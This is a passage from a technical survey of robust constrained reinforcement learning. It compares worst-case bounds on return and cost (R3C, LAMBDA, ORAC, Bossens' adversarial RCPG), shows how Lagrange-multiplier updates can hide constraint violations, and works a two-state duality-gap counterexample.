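then $W$ is at least the true worst-case cost everywhere. The right-hand side is one step of the exact worst-case calculation, and repeating that step lowers $W$ or leaves it alone until it reaches the true value. If the inequality fails by at most $\delta$, then $W+\delta/(1-\gamma)$ is still an upper bound, so with $\gamma=0.99$ a failure of 0.001 adds 0.1. For total variation sets, the sorting rule gives the inner maximum exactly. The catch is that the designer has to check every state, which is feasible for a table but not for camera images.

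Even with a perfect search, the bound can fail if the real dynamics lie outside the set. When the set consists of a few sampled models, we can estimate how often the real cost exceeds the bound. Suppose a designer draws $N$ models from a correct posterior, the probability distribution over models given the data, and doesn't use them to choose the policy. Given the data, the real dynamics can be treated as one more draw from the same distribution. The policy's real cost is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the $N+1$ costs, and it exceeds all the sampled costs with probability $1/(N+1)$.

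With five sampled models, the bounds on return and cost each have a one-in-six chance of failing, so at least one of them can fail up to a third of the time. Both bounds would hold if they were taken over a set of models that contained the real dynamics, but a sample doesn't guarantee this. Making both hold with 95 per cent probability takes 39 models, and more if the posterior is only approximate.

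### R3C: two critics and three simulators

Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, proposed an early algorithm for this problem, R3C (short for "robust return robust constraint"). It relies on two Bellman operators, which are rules for updating the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it:

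$$V_r(s)\leftarrow r+\gamma\min_{p}\mathbb E_{p}[V_r(s')],\qquad V_c(s)\leftarrow c+\gamma\max_{p}\mathbb E_{p}[V_c(s')].$$

Each update multiplies the largest difference between any two estimates by at most $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge to a single answer. Two neural networks, called critics, store the return values $V_r$ and the cost values $V_c$, and the agent maximizes $V_r-\lambda V_c$.

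In the experiments, the uncertainty set consists of three simulators that differ in one physical property, such as the mass of a pole on a cart (0.1, 0.2 or 0.5). The agent acts only in the unmodified simulator. After each action, every simulator computes the next state that action would have produced from the same starting state. The return critic learns from the next state with the lowest estimated return, and the cost critic learns from the one with the highest estimated cost. The two critics can use different simulators, and each can switch at the next step.

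This switching makes the estimates more cautious than those from any single simulator. Suppose a robot passes two doorways. In one simulator, the chance of a hazard is 0.2 at the first doorway and zero at the second, and in the other simulator these chances are reversed. The expected number of hazards is 0.2 in both, but a critic that takes the worst simulator at each step estimates 0.4.

Sampling one next state from each simulator can add more pessimism if the world is random. If a person steps out with probability 0.1 in all three simulators, and the samples are independent, at least one sample contains a person 27 per cent of the time, so the cost critic would learn 0.27 instead of 0.10. This does not happen in a deterministic physics simulator.

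Other errors can make the estimates too low. The modified simulators supply only the next state, so the agent never collects data on where a heavier pole would take it after several steps. The critics must extrapolate the values of states that the agent has rarely visited, so their outputs are not proven bounds.

### Does pessimism about return protect cost?

Mankowitz and colleagues trained versions of two standard control algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, that were robust in return only, cost only, both or neither. This is the most direct test of whether pessimism about reward also controls cost.

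There were six tasks. In three, a cart had to swing up a pole and keep it from moving too fast near the top, and the property that varied was the pole's mass, the damping of its joint or the damping of the cart's slider. Two tasks had a walking figure with limits on joint speed and a varying thigh or torso length. The last had a four-legged robot with limits on joint angles and a varying shin length. Each agent trained with three values of the varying property and then faced nine or ten new ones. "Overshoot" in the table is the amount by which the average cost per step exceeded the limit:

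| Estimates that use the worst case | D4PG return | D4PG overshoot | DMPO return | DMPO overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Return only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Using a worst-case model for return alone left the overshoot almost unchanged. Adding a separate worst-case model for cost reduced it by nearly half, with no loss of average return. The evidence on cost is reasonably good, mainly because both algorithms show the same pattern, but also because the overshoot figures have spreads of about 0.05. The differences in return are less certain because the returns have spreads of 57 to 93.

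The return-only agents still had a cost limit, but they estimated cost in the unmodified simulator. Their results show that training a policy to keep its return high in bad conditions does not by itself keep its cost low. The experiments did not include the shortcut of measuring cost inside the reward-worst model, which could do better or worse.

Even the fully robust agents exceeded their limits, probably because the tests went well beyond the training set. The limit was 0.1 or 0.115 in five of the six tasks, so an average overshoot of 0.10 is roughly as large as the limit. Torso lengths ran from 0.30 to 0.34 in training but from 0.42 to 0.57 in the tests. Across all six tasks, 39 of the 55 test values lay outside the training range, where no worst-case argument applies. When thigh length varied, however, the agents robust in cost stayed far below the limit, which Mankowitz and colleagues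 take as a sign of too much caution.

Two later comparisons support this, but more weakly, because their reward-only agents were not given a cost limit. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, planning for the worst-case reward broke the safety constraint in a gambling problem and on a slippery grid called Frozen-Lake, but not in a third task where the constraint was easy to meet. In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) trained agents against an opponent that disturbed a pole on a cart. An agent robust only in reward exceeded the cost limit from about the thousandth episode onward, while their method, RHC-UCRL, stayed below it.

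### LAMBDA: one model, two selections

R3C needs several simulators, which a designer working from a log does not have. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) gets varied predictions from one learned model instead. Its agent, LAMBDA, learns from camera images and keeps an approximate posterior over the model's weights rather than a single best setting. It builds this posterior from how the weights move during training, which takes less memory and computation than training several networks.

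For each policy update, LAMBDA draws five settings of the model's weights, simulates 15 steps ahead with each, and uses critics to estimate the return and cost after that. It takes the largest of the five return estimates and, separately, the largest of the five cost estimates. Both selections use the same simulated runs, so the model for cost needs no separate training.

Suppose five sampled models estimate the return of the robot's action as 5.5, 5.0, 5.9, 5.6 and 5.35, and its cost as 0.30, 0.24, 0.36, 0.28 and 0.33. LAMBDA would use a return of 5.9 and a cost of 0.36. Both come from the third model here, because the hazard lies on the most rewarding route. A designer who wants a cautious return estimate would use 5.0, from the second model, and still use 0.36 for cost.

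As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box without hitting obstacles. The cost limit was 25 per episode. LAMBDA finished with costs between 9.1 and 23.1 and was the only method to meet the limit in all six tasks. Its average return was 1.53 times that of an unconstrained agent. CPO, an established method that learns without a model, averaged 0.70 times and exceeded the limit in every task. LAMBDA's lead comes from one task, in which a four-legged robot walks to a goal. Over the other five, LAMBDA averaged 0.75 and CPO 0.98, so LAMBDA gave up some return for safety in those tasks.

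LAMBDA also failed to learn the box-pushing task, where the box hid the goal from the camera. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task within the cost limit.

An ablation tested the two selections by replacing them with an average over five models. That version was less safe, had lower returns and never learned the button task. But the change removed the optimism about reward and the pessimism about cost together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the safety came from the cost selection.

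LAMBDA's figures are not guarantees either. As and colleagues assume that the real dynamics lie within the range of the posterior, and even if the posterior were exact, the real cost would be higher than all five sampled costs about one time in six. The agent also learned partly by breaking the limit, and its average cost over training was above 25 per 1,000 steps in five of the six tasks.

### Bounds for exploring and bounds for deploying

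LAMBDA's choice of the highest return makes sense during learning, though it would be a mistake in a guarantee. An agent that assumes the best about unfamiliar places explores them, and the data it collects correct the estimate. Wendl and colleagues combine optimism about reward with pessimism about cost for the same reason.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses optimistic estimates of cost as well. Its method, ORAC, has no dynamics model and measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several critics. While exploring, ORAC nudges each action toward a high estimate of return and a low estimate of cost. The policy meant for deployment remains cautious and limits the average cost over the worst few per cent of runs.

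A maze experiment shows why a cautious estimate of cost can hold back learning. A short path costs 2, or 20 when a guard is present, while a long path always costs 4. The limit is 5 and applies to the worst 5 per cent of runs, so only the long path is acceptable. If an untrained critic puts the cost of the long path above 5, the agent avoids that path and never gathers the data to correct the estimate. With a guard present 10 per cent of the time, an existing cautious method learned to take the long path in three of ten training runs, and ORAC did so in eight. On harder tasks the gains were smaller. In a building-energy simulation, ORAC raised the reward from −1,418 to −1,299 while staying within the cost limit.

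McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration. Ganguly and colleagues are also optimistic about both return and cost when they choose the agent's policy, although they choose the opponent's behaviour pessimistically. They prove that the total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation shrinks toward zero. This long-run result does not bound the cost of the current policy.

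| Use | Estimate of return | Estimate of cost |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA, during learning | High | High |
| ORAC, when exploring | High | Low |
| RHC-UCRL, when choosing the agent's policy | High | Low |
| Guarantees for a deployed policy | Low | High |

A designer can move from exploring to deploying without retraining anything. Once the policy is final, they draw new models from the posterior, run the policy in each, and keep the lowest return and the highest cost.

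### What each method costs

Selecting from sampled models is the way to treat return and cost separately that requires the least computation. As and colleagues report that a million real steps took about 18 hours on one graphics card, with 12 million imagined steps per episode. Drawing five models instead of one multiplies the imagined steps by five, but the selection for cost reuses the runs already made for return and adds only a critic.

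Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, generate five possible next states for each recorded step without a learned model, by randomly stretching or shrinking the movement by up to 20 per cent. They rank these states by return and, separately, by cost, then average each ranking with more weight on the worse outcomes. The worst of the five gets 46 per cent of the weight and the best gets 6 per cent. Applying these weights to the five models in the robot example gives a return of 5.27 and a cost of 0.33. The policy therefore meets a cost budget of 0.35 when judged by the weighted cost, but exceeds it when judged by the largest cost, 0.36. The weighted figure is less conservative because it bounds an average over models, and a single plausible model can exceed it.

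They compared this approach with several others on five control tasks, each in a range of altered environments. Return and cost are relative to ordinary constrained learning:

| Training method | Policies within budget | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Five altered next states, equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Five altered next states, worst weighted most | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
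| Simulator varied in the property used for testing | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Simulator varied in a different property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversary trained to raise cost | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Training with the adversary produced slightly safer policies, but it required interfering with the agent's actions, which could be dangerous on a real robot. The adversary attacked only cost, so the comparison does not measure what a second adversary for return would add. With either method, nearly one policy in five still exceeded the cost budget.

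A pair of adversaries needs more computation, because each has to search again whenever the policy changes. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* repeats both gradient searches at every update and then needs simulated runs from both resulting models. However, the searches can reach models that a small sample would miss. A completed search for the highest cost in a set of models is at least as conservative as a selection among samples from that set. In the robot example, the search finds a cost of 0.40, while the five samples reached 0.36. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) also uses separate adversaries for reward and cost, but they alter what the agent observes rather than the dynamics.

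Training two complete models takes the most work, roughly doubling the fitting. If the models depend on the policy, as the ideal models for the correction term do, both need refitting as the policy changes. The extra work is justified mainly when one model can't serve both purposes, for instance when the ideal model for return gives no useful bound on cost. Two models fitted separately may also rely on different assumptions about the data, in which case their failure probabilities add up.

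## Setting the Lagrange multiplier when the model responds to it

Searching for two worst-case models at every policy update is expensive, so some methods search for only one. A Lagrangian method already trains the policy on a single quantity, return minus λ times cost. A designer can therefore train one adversarial model to make that same quantity as low as possible. For a fixed policy $\pi$, this gives the Lagrangian-worst model:

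$$P_\lambda=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\big\{J_r(\pi,P)-\lambda J_c(\pi,P)\big\}.$$

In ordinary constrained learning, λ only sets how heavily the policy is penalized for cost. Here it also determines which model supplies the estimates of return and cost. If λ is low, the search for that model depends almost entirely on return, and the cost under the resulting model can be well below the real one.

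### What the combined worst case guarantees

Every model $P$ in the uncertainty set has a return of at least $\min J_r$ and a cost of at most $\max J_c$. For any $\lambda\ge0$ it follows that

$$J_r(\pi,P)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi,P)-b\big)\;\ge\;\min_{P'\in\mathcal P}J_r(\pi,P')-\lambda\Big(\max_{P''\in\mathcal P}J_c(\pi,P'')-b\Big).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $P$, so the inequality also holds for the model that minimizes the left-hand side. The combined worst-case value is therefore never below the value built from separate worst cases. When λ is positive, the two values are equal only if a single model has both the lowest return and the highest cost.

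Suppose a designer promises a return of $L$ and accepts any policy whose combined value is at least $L$. Passing this test at a single positive λ guarantees neither the return nor the budget. For example, a policy can pass and still be over budget in some model in the set if a high return in that model makes up for the excess cost. Passing at every λ would guarantee both, because $\lambda=0$ tests the return alone and a large enough λ pushes the combined value below $L$ if the policy is over budget in any model.

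We can also limit how far the estimates are off. Let $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_c$ be the differences between the highest and lowest return and cost that the policy has anywhere in the set. The combined value of $P_\lambda$ is no higher than that of the cost-worst model or the reward-worst model, and rearranging those two comparisons gives

$$\max_{P}J_c(\pi,P)-J_c(\pi,P_\lambda)\le\frac{\Delta_r}{\lambda},\qquad J_r(\pi,P_\lambda)-\min_{P}J_r(\pi,P)\le\lambda\Delta_c .$$

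Raising λ tightens the limit on the cost error and loosens the limit on the return error. A designer could run the search twice, with a small λ and then a large one, but that again means using two worst-case models.

### The robot example as λ grows

Recall the robot whose action "go" leads to a fast lane (reward 10, cost 1), a slow lane (reward 5) or getting stuck (reward 0), with up to 0.1 of probability free to move. The Lagrangian values of the outcomes are $10-\lambda$, 5 and 0. The worst model moves probability from the highest of these to the lowest, so it changes when λ passes 5 and again when λ passes 10. With a budget of 0.35:

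| λ | Model (fast, slow, stuck) | Its return | Its cost | Combined value | Value from separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (any λ below 5) | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 4.95 | 4.35 |
| 7 (any λ from 5 to 10) | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.35 | 4.15 |
| 12 (any λ above 10) | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 5.40 | 3.90 |

The valid bounds are a return of at least 4.5 and a cost of at most 0.4. When $\lambda$ is below 5, the model gives the correct return bound but a cost bound of 0.2, which is half the valid one. When $\lambda$ is above 10, it gives the correct cost bound, but its return figure of 6.0 is not a valid lower bound. Between 5 and 10, both figures are wrong.

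The combined value is above 4.5 in every row, so a designer who promised 4.5 would accept the policy each time, even though its cost may be over budget. For $\lambda$ above 10, the combined value is $6.0-0.05\lambda$, which falls below 4.5 only when $\lambda$ exceeds 30.

### An update that lowers λ during a violation

The standard rule for updating λ is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat C-b)\big),$$

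where $\eta$ is a step size and $\hat C$ an estimate of cost. Suppose $\hat C$ is the cost in the Lagrangian-worst model, with $\eta=1$ and λ starting at 8. The model's cost is 0.3, so λ falls by 0.05 per update and reaches 5 after 60 updates. The model's cost then drops to 0.2, λ falls three times as fast, and after about 34 more updates it is zero. The real cost may have been 0.4 throughout.

In an ordinary constrained problem, λ should be zero when the constraint is slack, because a constraint that does not bind needs no penalty. Here the constraint looks slack partly because λ is low. As λ falls, the model's cost estimate becomes less pessimistic, and the lower estimate pushes λ down further.

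The starting value of λ matters too. When the model and policy are both fixed, the objective minimized over λ is a straight line, and *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the exact solution then jumps between extremes even when the cost estimates are exact. When the model responds to λ, the objective is the minimum of many straight lines and so is concave. In the example, it peaks at 5.5 when $\lambda=10$. A downhill update therefore takes λ to zero from any start below 10 and increases it without limit from any start above 10.

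When the policy responds to λ, starting λ high also fails. Suppose the robot can also take a detour with a known return of 3 and no cost. It prefers "go" while λ is below about 6.7 and the detour above that. If λ starts at 12, the robot takes the detour, the cost is zero and λ falls. Once λ passes 6.7, the robot switches to "go", whose modeled cost is 0.3 and later 0.2, so λ keeps falling to zero. Training ends with a policy that may be over budget, and the cost estimate used to update λ never shows the violation.

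This loop requires a model that is trained against λ. *SafeDreamer* (2023) also trains its policy with a Lagrangian on rewards and costs from imagined 15-step runs, but its world model is not trained adversarially, so it avoids this loop. Its cost estimates can still be wrong for other reasons.

### Two algorithms from Bossens

Bossens proposed two ways of training against the combined worst case. The first changes one line of RCPG, the algorithm of Russel and colleagues, so that it sorts next states by $V_r-\lambda V_c$ instead of by $V_r$ (or by $V_c$). It then moves probability as before. Because return and cost are discounted sums with the same $\gamma$, their combination behaves like an ordinary return with reward $r-\lambda c$, and the standard policy gradient still applies.

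Adversarial RCPG, the second method, replaces the sorting with a neural network that generates the next state. The network starts as a copy of the nominal model and gradually learns to lower the policy's Lagrangian. A second multiplier penalizes it for leaving the L1 set. Bossens computes this penalty's gradient on randomly chosen states and actions, because the network could otherwise learn to visit only those where it deviates little. One multiplier covers all states and actions, so it does not strictly enforce the limit, although Bossens reports that the network stayed within the set in practice.

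Both algorithms train λ on the cost of runs generated by the adversarial model, the rule that failed in the robot example. λ started at 50 in the inventory task, where a policy can meet the constraint from the beginning, and at 1 in the two grids, where the agent first has to find a path to the goal.

The score is again the return minus 500 for each unit of cost over budget, averaged over 20 training runs. For comparison, the last column repeats the best result from training against the reward-worst, cost-worst or nominal model:

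| Test | Learned adversary | Sorting by the Lagrangian | Best earlier alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −3,059 ± 1,342 | 32 ± 26 | −3,843 ± 1,568 (reward-worst) |
| Grid 1, A | −77 ± 20 | −191 ± 9 | −134 ± 20 (nominal) |
| Grid 1, B | −72 ± 19 | −274 ± 82 | −124 ± 19 (nominal) |
| Grid 2, A | −48 ± 10 | −317 ± 282 | −31 ± 8 (cost-worst) |
| Grid 2, B | −1,437 ± 107 | −1,451 ± 222 | −1,259 ± 101 (cost-worst) |

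The learned adversary came first or second in every test, which is the best evidence for the method. But the two versions share an objective, so the large differences between them must come from how they search for the model. On the first grid, sorting by the Lagrangian kept the agent within budget, but the agent never found the goal. On the second, where staying within budget was harder than reaching the goal, using the worst-case model for cost alone worked best. The score also resembles a Lagrangian with λ fixed at 500, so it is a more direct measure of the trade-off these algorithms optimize than of whether the budget holds in every model.

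### The mirror-descent version

Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, keep the single adversary and add convergence proofs. Mirror descent improves the policy in steps, penalizing each step by how far it moves from the previous policy. After each round of policy steps, the algorithm uses the same method to update the model so that the Lagrangian gets worse, and then adjusts λ.

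With exact gradients, the gap to the best robust Lagrangian shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ iterations. It shrinks exponentially if the objective includes a bonus for randomness, but the policy then converges to the optimum of that altered objective. With sampled data, an average error of $\epsilon$ requires about $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples, so halving the error takes eight times as many.

The constants make these rates less useful than they look. The $1/T$ bound contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^6$, which is a trillion at $\gamma=0.99$. The sampled result also assumes an uncertainty set whose radius shrinks like $(1-\gamma)^4$. With $\gamma=0.99$, four actions, one constraint and a constant of 1, the L1 radius is about $4\times10^{-9}$, whereas the robot's set has a radius of 0.2.

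The proofs require a convex, rectangular set of models and starting states that cover the whole state space. They also assume that for every model in the set, some policy stays strictly within budget. This is weaker than assuming that one policy stays within budget in every model. If one model puts the hazard behind the left door and another puts it behind the right, each model has a safe policy, but neither door is safe in both.

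The theorem on cost bounds the average, over training, of each policy's cost in the then-current adversarial model, not the cost-worst value. In the robot example with λ below 5, this average would be 0.2. The original objective would be strong enough because it takes the worst λ and the worst model together, which gives an unlimited penalty to any policy that exceeds the budget in some model. However, the proof uses the model that is worst for the current λ.

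One step of the proof also appears to be incomplete. It bounds the effect of the changing model by the difference between the first and last models. If the model moves back and forth and ends where it began, this difference can be much smaller than the total change.

Bossens and Nitanda tested the method on a pole-balancing task and two inventory tasks, in environments altered by varying amounts. The table compares training in the nominal model with training against the adversary after 200,000 steps for the pole and 400,000 for the others. The scores again subtract a penalty for cost over budget, and the figure in brackets is the lowest score in any tested environment:

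| Task and update rule for λ | Nominal model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|
| Pole, standard | 36.1 (−17.8) | 37.3 (12.3) |
| Pole, augmented | 35.0 (−28.3) | 36.5 (13.1) |
| Inventory, standard | −838 (−939) | −933 (−1,118) |
| Inventory, augmented | −838 (−939) | −838 (−940) |
| 3-D inventory, standard | −1,139 (−5,469) | −2,198 (−5,526) |
| 3-D inventory, augmented | −1,146 (−4,664) | −928 (−3,118) |

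The adversary clearly raised the lowest score on the pole task, but it made no difference or hurt on the simpler inventory task. On the 3-D task, it nearly doubled the average loss under the standard rule and helped only under the augmented one. So the benefit seems to depend as much on how λ changes as on the adversary.

The augmented rule replaces the floor of zero with a positive one:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big\{-\eta(\hat C-b),\;\lambda_k+\eta(\hat C-b)\big\}.$$

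The rule smooths training but doesn't stop the weight on cost from falling to zero, because the policy and the adversary train with $\lambda_k+\eta(\hat C-b)$, not with $\lambda_k$. In the robot example with $\eta=1$ and a model cost of 0.2, $\lambda_k$ settles at 0.15, but the weight that the adversary uses is $0.15-0.15=0$, so cost has no effect on its training.

### The case for a single adversary

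Using one adversary requires one search and one set of simulated runs per update, and a designer can reuse software and theory for ordinary reinforcement learning. It is also less conservative. Combining the robot's separate worst cases for reward and hazard cost gives a value of 3.9 at $\lambda=12$, but no single model in the set has a value below 5.4. A policy trained against the separate worst cases may give up return to protect against a combination that cannot occur.

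This argument is decisive when λ is a real price. If repairs and delays from each near miss cost a company the value of 12 parcels, net value is the right measure, and the Lagrangian-worst model gives an exact lower bound on it. A budget is different because a high return in the same model does not make a hazard cost of 0.4 acceptable when the limit is 0.35.

Gradual training is a separate advantage, because a designer can start any adversary, including one that attacks only cost, at the nominal model and strengthen it slowly. Bossens argues that facing the worst case from the first episode can prevent the agent from learning anything useful, and the first grid supports this.

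### Other ways to set λ

The most direct remedy is to update λ with the highest cost in the set while still training the policy against the single adversary. In the robot example, $\hat C$ is then 0.4, and λ rises whenever the robot chooses "go". This requires a second search for each update of λ, but λ usually changes more slowly than the policy. This remedy corrects the budget check but not the return estimate, so the designer still needs a reward-worst calculation for the final policy.

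Using the measured cost avoids a second search. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) sets λ from the real cost of each training episode, because a biased cost network would distort both the policy's gradient and λ. The drawback is that λ, like CAP's scale κ, rises only after real violations have happened. Measurements are also noisy. If 40 per cent of "go" runs really incur a cost of 1, it takes nearly 400 runs for the excess over 0.35 to reach two standard errors. Measured cost also comes from one environment, so it doesn't measure the cost under the other models that the data allow.

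Keeping separate critics for return and cost, as R3C does, lets the cost estimate stay pessimistic when λ is zero, but it requires a second network and a second worst-case selection. The cost critic must also be biased upward to counter the optimizer's curse. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an underestimate of cost in one state can spread to others. In its tests, a standard method severely underestimated cost and often broke the constraint, which the paper addresses with an upper confidence bound on cost. Separate models can also pull the policy in opposite directions. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) gives an example in which the two gradients cancel and training stops at a poor policy.

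The easiest change is to put a floor on λ. By the earlier inequality, λ must be at least $\Delta_r/\epsilon$ to keep the cost estimate within $\epsilon$ of the true maximum. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\Delta_r$ can be as large as 100, so an error of at most 1 may require a λ of 100. The floor then penalizes the policy's cost at that rate even when the policy is safely within budget. Suppose the robot's budget is 0.5, which "go" meets in every model. With a floor of 11, "go" has a combined worst case of $6.0-4.4=1.6$ before adding the budget term, so the robot takes the detour and gives up a guaranteed return of 4.5 for one of 3. Applying the floor only to the model's λ and leaving the policy's λ unconstrained avoids this loss, but the model is then close to a cost-worst model and no longer bounds return.

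Ganguly and colleagues instead charge only for cost above the budget. In the notation used here, their adversary minimizes

$$J_r(\pi,P)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi,P)-b\big),$$

with λ fixed at a high value. The penalty is never negative, so the minimum is always a valid lower bound on return, and a policy within budget pays nothing. But λ still has to be high enough. For the robot with a budget of 0.35, the adversary chooses the reward-worst model and its cost of 0.2 until λ exceeds 30. Ganguly and colleagues used 30 on one task and 50 on another, chosen by hand. Their limit on lost return also grows with λ, so a very high setting weakens the theory's promise about performance.

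### When λ, the model and the policy move together

Even with the correct cost estimate, λ can keep oscillating. Suppose the robot has its detour again, the budget is 0.35, and we update λ from the cost-worst model. When λ is below 6.7, the robot chooses "go", the highest cost is 0.4 and λ rises by 0.05. When λ is above 6.7, the robot takes the detour, the cost is zero and λ falls by 0.35. The robot therefore chooses "go" in seven updates out of eight. The average cost is exactly 0.35, but a designer who stops training at a random moment will probably deploy "go", which may be over budget. A policy that chooses "go" with probability 7/8 on each run meets the budget, with a guaranteed return of 4.3.

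Oscillation is also common without an adversary. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) attributes it to the standard rule for updating λ, which adds up past violations (integral control). λ is still high after the cost has come down, so the policy overcorrects, and the cost and λ oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart. The paper damps the oscillation by adding terms that react to the current violation and its trend. *CSPO* (2026) notes that these terms bring more settings to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the disturbances acting on the cost so that the controller can cancel them. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds a quadratic term that makes λ respond continuously instead of jumping.

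An adversary that depends on λ also makes the estimates change suddenly. When the robot's λ moves from 9.9 to 10.1, the model's cost rises by a third and its return by a fifth, although the policy has not changed. In a larger problem, re-sorting the next states can change the dynamics at every state and action at once. Bossens attributes the oscillations of RCPG in the inventory task to such jumps. Training was smooth for all versions on the second grid, where the L1 radii were below 0.1, but only for the learned adversary on the first, where the radii were 0.25 to 0.7. A KL set would also soften the jumps, because its worst model changes gradually with the values.

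The usual advice is to update λ more slowly than the policy. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) requires a large difference in learning speed, so that λ responds to a policy that has nearly settled. Bossens uses a learning rate for λ ten times smaller than for the policy, but gives the policy and the adversary the same rate. Bossens and Nitanda update the model for several steps in each round. They found that a strong adversary combined with small policy steps could gradually reduce performance. They attribute this to the large changes in λ when a constraint starts or stops binding, which change the adversary's objective. Their remedy is to restart the schedule that limits the policy's steps whenever the model moves more than half the permitted distance from the nominal one.

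Updating λ more slowly or smoothly does not correct a wrong cost estimate. A well-damped controller that receives an estimate of 0.2 when the real cost is 0.4 will bring λ to zero without oscillation, so a stable training curve is not evidence that the policy is within budget.

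## Finding a good policy once both bounds are in place

R3C and several later algorithms use a Lagrangian to search for a policy, with one worst-case model for return and another for cost. In an ordinary constrained MDP, penalizing cost with the right weight λ gives the same optimal value as the constrained problem. With two worst-case models, there may be no λ that leads to the best policy, and with many constraints even finding a policy that meets them can be intractable.

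### Why the usual proof fails

The usual proof describes a policy by its visiting frequencies, the discounted share of time it spends on each action in each state. Under one set of dynamics, return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by reward, and cost is their sum weighted by hazard cost. For any two policies, a third has frequencies that are exactly the average of theirs, so if we plot every policy as a point, with cost on one axis and return on the other, the points fill a convex region. For every point on the region's upper edge, some λ gives that point the highest score.

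With two worst-case models, return depends on the frequencies under one model and cost on the frequencies under the other. A policy that matches the average of two other policies' frequencies under the first model generally does not do so under the second. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* notes that the Lagrangian therefore no longer equals the return for some combined reward in a single environment, so the standard argument no longer applies. The result could still be true, though, and for some time nobody had an example in which the Lagrangian gave the wrong answer.

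### A two-state counterexample

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* gives an example that can be solved by hand. Suppose the warehouse robot is either working or resting. Each step of work earns a reward of 1 and each step of rest earns a safety reward of 1, so each step of work has a hazard cost of 1. After a rest, the robot always returns to work. While working, it can carry on or try to rest. If it tries to rest, it stays at work with probability $p$, which can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The discount factor is 0.5 and the robot starts at work.

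A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities every time it visits a state. Here it comes down to one number $x$, the probability of trying to rest. In the model with staying probability $p$, return and safety reward are

$$J_r=\frac{4}{2+x(1-p)},\qquad J_s=\frac{2x(1-p)}{2+x(1-p)}.$$

They add up to 2 in every model, because each step earns one or the other. Return is lowest when resting is easy ($p=0.25$), and safety reward is lowest when resting is hard ($p=0.75$):

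$$\min_p J_r=\frac{16}{8+3x},\qquad \min_p J_s=\frac{2x}{8+x}.$$

The paper illustrates the gap with a required safety reward of 1, but no policy can guarantee more than 2/9, the value at $x=1$. A reward of 1 would require $x=8$, which is impossible because $x$ is a probability. The reported gap of 21/22 also has the wrong sign, since the constrained optimum cannot exceed the Lagrangian one. The theorem is still correct, as an example with a lower threshold shows.

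Suppose the safety reward must be at least 0.1, which is the same as a cost budget of 1.9 out of a possible 2. The best stationary policy tries to rest with probability $x=8/19$, just enough to meet the threshold, and guarantees a return of 19/11, or about 1.727.

For a given λ, the Lagrangian method instead maximizes $\min J_r+\lambda(\min J_s-0.1)$. The maximum is always at one of the extremes. Never resting scores $2-0.1\lambda$, and always trying to rest scores $16/11+(11/90)\lambda$. The larger of the two scores is smallest at $\lambda=27/11$, where both equal 193/110, or about 1.755. This is the dual value, which exceeds the true optimum by 3/110.

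The gap arises because the guaranteed return is not linear in the guaranteed safety reward $v$. It equals $(2-v)/(1+v)$, a curve that lies below the straight line between its endpoints. Maximizing the Lagrangian gives only the endpoints, and the dual value lies on the line. If $p$ were known, the return would be $2-v$, which is linear, so there would be no gap.

The gap here is only 1.6 per cent of the return, but in the same example with $\gamma=0.99$ it reaches about 5 per cent at the least favourable threshold. The direction of the gap matters more than its size. The dual value is too high, so a designer who reports it as a guarantee promises 1.755 when no stationary policy within budget can guarantee more than 1.727.

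Gradient training also never settles on the best policy. A robot that never rests starts trying to rest only once λ exceeds 3, and a robot that always tries to rest stops trying only once λ drops below about 2.0. The standard update raises λ in the first case and lowers it in the second, so if λ changes slowly, it cycles between 2 and 3 while the policy jumps from one extreme to the other. At $\lambda\approx2.48$ the gradient is zero at the best policy, but that point is a minimum of the Lagrangian, so gradient ascent moves away from it.

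Planning with the reward-worst model alone is worse. With $p=0.25$, trying to rest with probability 8/57 appears to give the required safety reward of 0.1 and a return of 1.9. If resting is actually hard, the same policy gives a safety reward of only 1/29, or about 0.034, which is about a third of the requirement.

### A coin flip at the start

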